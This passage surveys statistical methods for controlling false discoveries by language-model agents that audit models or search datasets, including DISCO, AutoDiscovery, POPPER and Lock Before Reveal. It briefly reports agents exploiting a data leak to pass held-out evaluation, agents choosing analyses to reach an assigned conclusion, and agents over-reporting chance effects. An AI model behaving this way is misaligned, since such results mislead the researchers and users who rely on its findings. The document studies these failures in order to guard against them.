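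| Handedness | Activities that affect how often it draws right-handed people | 400 |
| Symmetry | Patterns that it completes well or badly as mirror images | 400 |

They ran the word-count task with three different auditing models, which makes seven set-ups in all.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviours, so Madras and colleagues used replication to estimate which reported behaviours were true. For each one, a fresh agent sent 100 new prompts and calculated a new p-value. A behaviour counted as a true discovery if that p-value was at most 0.05. They estimated the FDR mainly with Storey's method, which here doubles the share of replication p-values above 0.5.

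The doubling can exaggerate the false discovery rate (FDR). If an effect runs opposite to the claim, its p-value will nearly always exceed 0.5, and the estimate counts that false discovery about twice. For one auditor on the hedging task, the estimated FDR was 100%, but only 76% of its findings failed to replicate. The estimate could also be too low, because the same language model carried out both the search and the replication, so a mistake in how it graded answers could recur and make a false behaviour look real.

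### Auditors that do not run tests

Madras and colleagues first let five kinds of auditor report whatever they judged to be a behaviour, without any statistical test. They put the resulting FDRs at roughly 40% to 95%. Individual results ranged from 8% for one auditor on the word-count task to 100% for several combinations of auditor and task.

Models' self-reports were especially unreliable on the text tasks. In one symmetry run, the self-report described frequent failures on dense patterns and dark backgrounds, but the model completed 99 of 100 such images correctly.

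A simple remedy is to test the auditor's hypotheses on prompts it has not seen. The auditor uses half of the prompts to propose hypotheses, up to a maximum number fixed beforehand. A program divides the other half equally among the proposed hypotheses, calculates a p-value for each from the answers to its prompts and converts it into an e-value. It then applies e-BH, the version of BH for e-values, at a target FDR of 10%. With 900 prompts and 15 hypotheses, each hypothesis is tested on 30 prompts.

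| Auditor | FDR, text | FDR, images | With wrapper, text | With wrapper, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report: asks the model to describe itself | 93% | 67% | 1% | 19% |
| Uniform probing: spreads prompts over fixed categories | 70% | 67% | 2% | 7% |
| Repeated probing: fewer categories, several answers per prompt | 63% | 59% | 2% | 10% |
| Adaptive red teaming: uses earlier answers to write edge cases | 45% | 51% | 0% | 10% |
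| Investigator: keeps a log and adapts to everything in it | 27% | 53% | 2% | 10% |

The wrapper cut true discoveries by 36% on average. Uniform probing lost about three-quarters of its true discoveries on the text tasks, while adaptive red teaming lost a sixth.

Part of this loss is probably avoidable. Madras and colleagues chose e-BH because it controls the FDR under any dependence between hypotheses. But the wrapper tests each hypothesis on its own new prompts, so if the model has no memory of earlier prompts, the p-values are independent once the list of hypotheses is fixed. Ordinary BH would then also control the FDR, and it generally needs less evidence to reject a hypothesis.

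### How DISCO works

The wrapper spends the same number of prompts on a hopeless hypothesis as on a promising one. DISCO instead tests as it searches:

1. The proposer, a language model, either picks a hypothesis that is still active or writes a new one.
2. For a new hypothesis, the program fixes the statistical test and the null value before sending any prompts.
3. A separate language model writes a batch of new prompts. It sees the hypothesis and the earlier prompts for it, but no answers.
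4. The target model answers, and the program calculates a p-value, converts it into an e-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the result.
5. The program freezes the hypothesis if its running e-value has reached a threshold, 50 in the main experiments, or if it has had three batches. A frozen hypothesis gets no more prompts.
6. When the budget runs out, the program applies e-BH to all the running e-values, correcting for the number of hypotheses it actually tested.

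The last step provides the main gain. A budget of 900 prompts in batches of 30 allows up to 30 hypotheses. If the program had to correct for all 30 at a target false discovery rate of 10%, e-values of 50 would count as discoveries only if there were at least six of them. If it tested 12 hypotheses and could correct for 12, three such e-values would be enough.

This correction would ordinarily be invalid, because a program can use its results to decide how many hypotheses to test. Suppose every null hypothesis is true. For hypothesis number k, the program computes an e-value that equals 10 × k with probability 1/(10 × k) and 0 otherwise, and it stops at the first nonzero e-value. That e-value is exactly large enough for e-BH to declare one discovery among k hypotheses at the 10% level. With a limit of 30 hypotheses, the program makes a false discovery about a third of the time.

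DISCO prevents this by hiding most of the results from the proposer. In the simplest version, it shows the proposer only whether each running e-value is above or below the freezing threshold. The exact e-values of true null hypotheses that stay below the threshold therefore cannot influence how many hypotheses the proposer goes on to test. The guarantee has to account separately for true null hypotheses that reach the threshold, because the proposer can see that they did.

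### The guarantee

For this two-bin version, Madras and colleagues prove that

FDR ≤ α × E + K × P.

Here K is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows, and P is the probability that a true null hypothesis reaches the freezing threshold. E is the average e-value of a true null hypothesis that has stayed below the threshold, maximised over the permitted numbers of batches. If no true null hypothesis reaches the threshold, the usual e-BH argument gives the first term. If at least one does, the second term comes from assuming the worst case, in which every discovery is false.

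An auditor can calculate E and P by simulation before sending any prompts. With α = 0.05, K = 30, a threshold of 200 and three batches per hypothesis, one way of converting p-values gives E = 1.00 and P = 0.00006, so the bound is 5.2%. With a threshold of 50 and a conversion with more aggressive betting, E = 0.75 and P = 0.0026. The bound rises to about 12%, of which 30 × 0.0026 contributes 7.8 percentage points.

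Giving the proposer more detail weakens the guarantee. If it can distinguish weak from moderate evidence below the threshold, it can pick out true null hypotheses whose evidence is moderate by chance, and their average e-value may be well above 1. In one three-bin example, the bound is 28%.

The experiments used a version of the bound calculated after each run from the number of batches and the final bin of each hypothesis. This version is often tighter, but it holds only if no true null hypothesis reached the threshold. Madras and colleagues put the chance that one did at about 3% on average and 6.1% at most. Adding the average to the 10% target gives an overall limit of about 13% in a typical run.

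The proof requires each answer to depend only on its prompt, which rules out a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. It also requires the p-values of true null hypotheses to have a known distribution. Without the second condition, a cruder bound of α + K/(freezing threshold) still holds, where K is the number of hypotheses. With 30 hypotheses and a threshold of 50, the second term adds 60 percentage points to α. The threshold would have to be 3,000 to reduce this to one point.

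### What DISCO found

Madras and colleagues compared DISCO with a similar loop that shows the proposer everything but corrects for the maximum number of hypotheses. They also tried a loop that tests each hypothesis alone and accepts it once its e-value reaches 10, but this does not guarantee FDR control.

| Method | True discoveries per run, text | True discoveries per run, images | FDR, text | FDR, images |
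|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator with wrapper | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2% | 10% |
| Loop with correction for the maximum | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1% | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0% | 1% |
| Loop that tests each hypothesis alone | 7.9 | 5.9 | 1% | 1% |

DISCO made over 60% more true discoveries than the loop that corrects for the maximum. One of its verified findings was that an image model generates orange cats more often when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one.

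The DISCO figures average two versions. In one, the proposer saw only three bins. In the other, it saw exact e-values and summaries of the answers, but this version's guarantee can become worthless if a hypothesis ends just below the freezing threshold. On the text tasks, the restricted proposer made 8.9 true discoveries per run and the informed one made 5.3, so hiding the answers did not seriously harm the search. On images, the two were nearly equal.

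The gain did not extend to the symmetry task, where DISCO averaged 1.05 true discoveries and the loop with the stricter correction averaged 1.00. Madras and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at predicting which visual patterns will cause problems, and no correction can make up for unpromising hypotheses.

Testing each hypothesis alone gave an FDR of only 1% in these tasks, but in a simulated search where real effects were rare, the FDR exceeded every target. The difference probably reflects the share of proposed hypotheses that were true. An auditor who does not know that share cannot rely on testing each hypothesis alone.

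DISCO's FDR was also far below the 10% target. With a 2.5% target, it would have made only about 8% fewer true discoveries on text and 4% fewer on images, so a cautious auditor could reasonably choose the stricter target.

On the handedness task, DISCO averaged 13 true discoveries from only 20 batches of prompts, but many of these discoveries may be versions of one general finding, that the model usually draws right-handed people.

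### Prompts, wording and reuse

Madras and colleagues warn that a behaviour found with the program's prompts may not appear with prompts produced in other ways. A language model asked for varied requests about cats will write some kinds of request far more often than real users do. The p-value applies to requests generated by the model, and the replication drew its prompts in much the same way.

Badly posed hypotheses are another weakness. With a target FDR of 10%, the wrapped self-report auditor had an FDR of 19% on images overall and 29% on the handedness task. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of its hypotheses were too vague to test consistently. If the agents that test and replicate a finding interpret its wording differently, they are testing different null hypotheses, and no cut-off can correct for that.

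Auditors using DISCO also cannot reuse answers. For instance, an auditor who finds that a behaviour holds only for dessert recipes has to test the narrower claim as a new hypothesis, with new prompts. Madras and colleagues leave open whether a method could control the FDR while letting auditors revise a hypothesis or reuse its data.

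## Language-model agents that search a dataset for findings

Language-model agents can now carry out an entire search on an uploaded table. They propose a hypothesis in ordinary language, write code to test it, interpret the output and use it to choose the next hypothesis. An analyst cannot count the hypotheses an agent could have written in free text. The agent also decides how to clean the data, which records to drop and which test to run.

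### AutoDiscovery

AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), starts from a dataset without a research question. Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) describes runs of up to 500 hypotheses. As of an update dated 29 May 2026, users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses in fields from oncology to music cognition.

The search looks for results that change a language model's mind, a quantity called Bayesian surprise. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Open-ended Scientific Discovery via Bayesian Surprise*, set out the method:

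1. A language model proposes a hypothesis, and the program asks the model n times whether it is true. If k₁ answers are "true", the prior belief has a mean of (1 + k₁)/(2 + n).
2. Other agents plan an analysis, write the code, run it and check the output.
3. The program shows the model the result and asks n more times. If k₂ answers are "true", the mean becomes (1 + k₁ + k₂)/(2 + 2n).
4. The result counts as surprising if the mean has crossed 0.5.
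5. The program picks an earlier hypothesis to build on, favouring branches that have produced many surprises and branches it has barely explored.

If a hypothesis gets two "true" answers out of ten before the analysis and ten out of ten after it, its estimated probability rises from 0.25 to 0.59, which counts as a surprise.

Ai2's main example comes from breast-cancer data, where patients with mutations in the gene PIK3CA had fewer mutations in TP53 than expected by chance. The mean belief rose from 0.50 to 0.82. Under the published formula it could not have passed 0.75, so the hosted version apparently gives more weight to the result.

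Neither Ai2's announcement nor Agarwal and colleagues' account of the search mentions a correction for multiple tests. The model updates its belief in each hypothesis based on how it interprets that hypothesis's result, regardless of the results for the other 499. If a run tested 500 true null hypotheses at the 0.05 level, about 25 would be significant.

Rewarding surprise probably makes this worse because it steers the search towards hypotheses that are unlikely to be true. If the model's prior beliefs are roughly right and each test has 80% power, 1.5% of the significant results are false among hypotheses with an 80% chance of being true, compared with 54% among those with a 5% chance.

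In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, more of the surprises went from supported to unsupported than the reverse. The FDR does not cover these surprises, where the error to fear is concluding that a real effect is absent. The model may make this error if an analysis has low power.

Retries can also bias the findings. The programming agent gets up to six attempts at each analysis, and the agent that decides whether to send the code back has already seen the output. A bug that hides an expected effect may therefore be more likely to get fixed than one that creates an interesting effect.

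Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets with 500 hypotheses each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search strategies, and human experts agreed that about two-thirds of the surprises they rated were surprising. Annotators who checked 175 analyses from one dataset judged about 98% of the experiments valid and about 98% of the code faithful to the plan. These checks do not establish whether the findings would hold in new data, because a sound analysis of a chance pattern would pass all of them.

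AutoDiscovery provides the code for every result, so users can add error control themselves. They would upload only part of the records, choose a shortlist from the output and rerun its code on the remaining records, correcting for the number of results on the shortlist. Repeating the search on null datasets is less practical because reaching a p-value of 0.05 takes 19 null runs. In May 2026 a new account came with 500 credits, enough for one full run, and the null runs would use another 9,500.

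### A search with the held-out test built in

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that includes a test on held-out data. The method looks for features of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. A sparse autoencoder turns each text's embedding into a set of features, and a regression keeps the features that best predict the outcome. A language model then reads texts in which a feature is active and describes what they share, for example "mentions being surprised or shocked". Finally, a language model labels held-out texts by whether they fit the description, and the labels go into an ordinary statistical test.

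The description may fit the feature badly, so Movva and colleagues work out how much predictive strength this can cost. Let S be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property, with outcomes scaled from 0 to 1. They prove that

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ,

where δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller share of texts without the property). Precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active. If both are 90%, and the feature and the description each apply to 10% of texts, δ is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. A feature that separates the outcomes by 0.30 then has a description that separates them by at least 0.19.

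On three real tasks (headlines, speeches in Congress and restaurant reviews), 45 of 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods. Sixty true null hypotheses would give about three significant results at the 0.05 level, so chance cannot explain 45. As with any test on held-back data, the correction has to cover only those 60 hypotheses. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) goes further by pairing hypotheses generated in bulk with new multiple-testing methods for the whole list.

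### How often agents report effects that do not exist

Researchers can measure an agent's false positives by giving it data with no effect. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) took customer and user records from real databases and randomly assigned an imaginary treatment. Eleven language models each analysed 240 such experiments. The models had ten rounds to change how the analysis adjusted for each person's history, and they saw the estimate and p-value each time. They then had to tell a product team whether the effect was significant.

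Depending on the model, 9.6% to 12.5% of the experiments ended with a significant effect, compared with at most 5% for a valid 95% interval. When the program fixed the analysis of each batch of data before revealing its outcomes, the range was 5.4% to 7.9%. Pooled over the models, the rate was 11.1% without this restriction and 6.8% with it.

The models' first analyses, chosen before they saw any outcome, already had a false positive rate of 7.5%, so search does not account for the whole excess over 5%. Some of that initial excess may be chance. If all the models analysed the same 240 experiments, a true rate of 5% would give an observed rate between about 2% and 8%. The increase from search is also small for ten attempts, because they were versions of one comparison and mostly agreed. Ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. An agent that can change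 the outcome variable or the subgroup has many more chances of finding a false positive.

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents more freedom. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, and had to report whether its forecasts would beat the historical average. In 110 samples with nothing to predict, the false positive rates of four agents ranged from 16% to 44%. A conventional regression test of nine predictors with Holm's correction produced false positives in 8% of the same samples.

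Liu had not told the agents how much evidence to require, so their high rates partly reflect a lenient standard. In a second experiment, one added sentence told three of the agents to report success only if they would reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, allowing for every specification they had tried. In the samples with a real effect, the predictor explained 1% of the variation in returns:

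| Agent | No effect, original prompt | No effect, 5% rule | Real effect, original prompt | Real effect, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |
| Holm-corrected test | 8% | – | 56% | – |

At these rates, if one dataset in ten contained such a predictor, about 80% of Opus's reported successes would be false with the original prompt and about 38% with the rule. For Sol, the rule also removed nearly all the true reports. When Liu loosened the conventional test until it produced as many false positives as each agent, none of the three commercial agents was clearly better than the test at detecting real effects.

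The verdicts also depended on irrelevant wording. In a separate set of samples, Terra reported success 34% of the time after a sentence saying that prediction was very unlikely to work, and 87% of the time after a sentence saying that earlier research had found a genuine signal. A p-value from a fixed procedure would have been the same in both cases.

### Invalid tests

An agent can also get a single test wrong, which no correction for multiplicity will fix. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 425 tasks from published studies and teaching material in economics, biology and medicine. In each task, an agent gets a question and a dataset and has to choose a test, run it and decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. In one example, GPT-5.4 noticed extreme outliers, fitted an ordinary linear regression anyway and reported an association that a rank-based test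 did not support.

| Model | Correct decision, easy | Correct decision, hard | P-value also close, easy | P-value also close, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 58% | 65% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71% | 47% | 54% | 26% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87% | 66% | 64% | 33% |

A coin toss would make the correct decision half the time, so 58% on the hard tasks is poor. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

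Fisher-R1 is a small open model that Miao and colleagues trained on simulated datasets, where they could compute the right answer. It first imitated 3,851 worked analyses by a larger model and then learned by trial and error. Nine-tenths of its reward depended on how close its p-value was to the reference, measured on the scale of standard errors, and one-tenth on whether it reached the right decision about significance. This favours sound analysis over a lucky decision. If the reference p-value is 0.04, an answer of 0.06 scores 0.76 out of 1 although it leads to the opposite decision, while an answer of 0.0001 scores 0.24 although the decision is right.

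The trained models did much better than the original models, but they still got two-thirds of the p-values on hard tasks wrong. Miao and colleagues tested only single hypotheses and left corrections for multiple comparisons to future work.

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) audited three hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation, all generated by the autonomous research agent KOSMOS. They compared each proposed gene or gene set with thousands chosen at random from the same dataset.

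The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly through the gene p53. The data covered four cell lines, and 76% of random gene sets did at least as well. The ordinary test could not have been significant at the 0.05 level, because four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways and even a perfect rank correlation has a two-sided p-value of 2/24 = 0.083.

The second was a pair of genes whose activity should predict the response of breast-cancer cells. OGT was unremarkable, but CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat call this finding well supported. The third was a set of 12 genes meant to predict relapse after prostate-cancer treatment. It ranked patients better than 98% of random sets did, but its estimated effect on risk was ordinary, so they judge it uncertain.

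The verdict on CDO1 is too generous because the audit used the same data as KOSMOS and calculated its p-value of 0.0039 as if CDO1 had been chosen in advance. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes did as well as CDO1 or better. If KOSMOS compared as few as 13 genes before choosing CDO1, the result would fail a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level. Testing CDO1 in new cell lines would settle the question.

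### Unrecorded analyses and familiar data

Human analysts also try several analyses and report the best one. Agents make this much easier, and may leave readers no record of how many attempts were discarded. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same data from a US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both had to use defensible methods.

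Both agents succeeded. The first reported that the depression score fell by 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second reported a rise of 0.005 points (p = 0.855). The results conflict less than they seem to, because the second analysis was much less precise and its 95% interval (−0.050 to +0.060) includes the first agent's estimate. But a reader who saw only one of the two reports could not tell that the agent had chosen its methods to reach that answer.

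A newer problem is that a language model may already contain information about the dataset, because models are trained on text that includes public surveys and the papers about them. In Liu's study, Opus could recall some historical returns of standard investment strategies without any tools. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, warn that in the extreme case a model could correctly predict which tests will be significant.

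Splitting the data does not solve this, because the model's training data may include information about both halves. Suppose a chance association has a p-value of 0.0027 in a full survey, and the model was trained on a paper that reports it. If an analyst then splits the survey at random and the model proposes that association, it will be significant in the same direction in the held-back half about 59% of the time. A chance association proposed without knowledge of those records would be significant in the same direction 2.5% of the time. The safest held-back data are records collected after the model's training ended, or private records that cannot have been in its training data. Renaming the columns and rescaling the values, as Liu did, makes familiar data harder to recognise.

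An agent can also exploit a leak between the training and evaluation parts of a dataset. In some of Liu's samples, the simulation drew its random shocks from a limited pool, so the same sequences recurred in the training and evaluation periods. Some of the agents' forecasting programs looked up these sequences to predict the next return. Their forecasts did well on the withheld months but would have been worthless on real data.

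### POPPER

Huang and colleagues' system, POPPER, tests one claim at a time by trying to refute its consequences. For a claim such as "this gene regulates that immune signal", it works as follows:

1. A design agent proposes a measurable consequence with its own null hypothesis. It sees the names of the tables and columns and the earlier p-values, but no data.
2. A second model discards the proposal if its null hypothesis does not follow from the null hypothesis of the main claim.
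3. An execution agent writes the code and computes a p-value.
4. The program converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into a running total.
5. POPPER accepts the claim if the total reaches 1/α and otherwise continues until it runs out of tests.

At α = 0.1 the total has to reach 10, and with the conversion 0.5/√p two p-values of 0.02 are enough.

Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of real datasets. On three collections of claims, POPPER accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the false claims, close to or below the 10% limit, and 58% to 64% of the true ones. Combining the p-values with Fisher's method instead, which assumes independence and a fixed number of tests, raised the false positive rate to between 17% and 31%. Removing the second model's check raised it to between 13% and 34%.

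The guarantee depends on how well the language models perform. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, POPPER accepted 78% of the false claims in one collection. Each e-value must also be valid given the data used before it, and this can fail if two tests use the same records. Shuffled columns are also an easy null case, because they contain no real effects that could produce misleading results. Fa and Culjak point to a false positive in POPPER's error analysis, where a real genetic association in one type of blood cell suggested regulation that does not exist.

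POPPER controls the error rate for each claim separately, so if a user submits 1,000 false claims at α = 0.1, POPPER may accept 100 of them. Huang and colleagues leave FDR control to future work, though a user could apply e-BH directly to the accumulated e-values. POPPER would then have to keep testing after a claim's e-value reaches 10, because at a target FDR of 10%, an e-value of exactly 10 is enough only if every claim on the list is accepted.

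### Fixing each analysis before its data arrive

He and colleagues lowered the false positives in their experiment with a method called Lock Before Reveal. The data come in ten batches. For each batch, the program locks the current analysis, then reveals the outcomes and permanently records the batch's estimate. The agent can use those outcomes only to improve the analysis of later batches. The final estimate is the average of the ten batch estimates.

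Because treatment is randomly assigned, each batch's estimate is unbiased for any analysis chosen without seeing that batch. The average of these estimates is therefore unbiased, however the agent searches.

Unlike an ordinary split, Lock Before Reveal uses all the data for estimation. He and colleagues compared it with setting aside three batches for the search and estimating from the other seven. Losing three-tenths of the data widens a confidence interval by about 20%, which a better analysis could not fully offset, so the split gave intervals 2% to 7% wider than no adjustment, while Lock Before Reveal gave intervals 13% to 17% narrower.

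The proof requires treatment assigned at random with known probabilities, so it does not cover surveys or medical records. It also applies to only one treatment effect, so an agent that examined 100 outcomes this way would have 100 p-values and would still need BH or a similar procedure.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Researchers also use language models to measure data, for example by labeling thousands of diary entries. They can then try different prompts until the labels support their hypothesis. Ordinary preregistration does little to prevent this, because researchers can try the prompts privately before they register one.

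*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register the full analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible, then run the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody could have tuned a prompt against that model before registration. For the models in the study, the median wait for an eligible release would have been 10.3 days.

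The researchers tested 11 configurations on 20 models, using two tasks whose true answers they knew. Models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated in one task, and which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories in the other. A configuration that produced a false effect on one model did not produce it on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In their preregistered run, six of seven false effects disappeared. Real effects reappeared on another model about as often as they did when the researchers repeated the measurement with the same model.

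About a quarter of the false effects survived, and the method has no formal bound on that share. The diary figure partly reflects a lenient definition. A result counted as a false effect if a model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs when the true share was half, and random answers would do that 31% of the time. False effects carried over to the next model in 12 of 44 cases (27%), which is roughly the rate a fresh set of random answers would produce. This suggests that the next model removes the benefit of tuning, and that a stricter cut-off would stop more of the remaining false effects.

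The protocol protects one registered analysis against a tuned prompt. The texts stay the same, so every accurate model will find any chance pattern they contain. An agent that produces a list of findings needs a method that counts all its tests, such as LORD++ with Sargsyan's budget-enforcing software, or DISCO if it can collect new data for each hypothesis.

### Error rates or useful leads

Developers and critics disagree about how to judge these systems. Ai2 describes AutoDiscovery's output as possible research directions. On this view, a false lead means one wasted follow-up study, while a correction strict enough for hundreds of tests could hide an important one. The oncologists who worked with Ai2 found the PIK3CA result striking, and a peer-reviewed paper included several of AutoDiscovery's social-science findings after independent verification. Nusrat and Nusrat similarly see KOSMOS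 as most useful for generating ideas that people then test.

Fa and Culjak accept that agents generate useful hypotheses, but object to publishing those hypotheses as conclusions. They argue that when analysis takes little effort, it produces plausible claims faster than scientists can check them. They want every claim made without an experiment to come with serious attempts to refute it, which agents can now make with almost no effort.

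Error rates still matter when findings are judged by usefulness, because whether a list of leads is worth following depends on how many are false. Ai2 reports how many hypotheses users generated, but not what share of those they followed up held in new data. A few successes among 46,000 hypotheses are compatible with almost any share. Liu's study measured usefulness directly, by using an agent's forecasts when it reported success and the historical average otherwise. When the data contained a real predictor, this strategy explained 0.16% to 0.17% of the variation in later returns for the commercial agents, compared with 0.23% when it was based on the Holm-corrected test. When the data contained no real predictor, every agent's forecasts did worse than the historical average.

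Attempts to refute a finding need the same scrutiny. Fa and Culjak's second agent found no link between vitamin D and depression by choosing an analysis too imprecise to detect the first agent's effect. An agent told to refute a claim can do this just as easily when the claim is true, so a failed confirmation should count against the claim only if the analysis had enough power to detect the effect.
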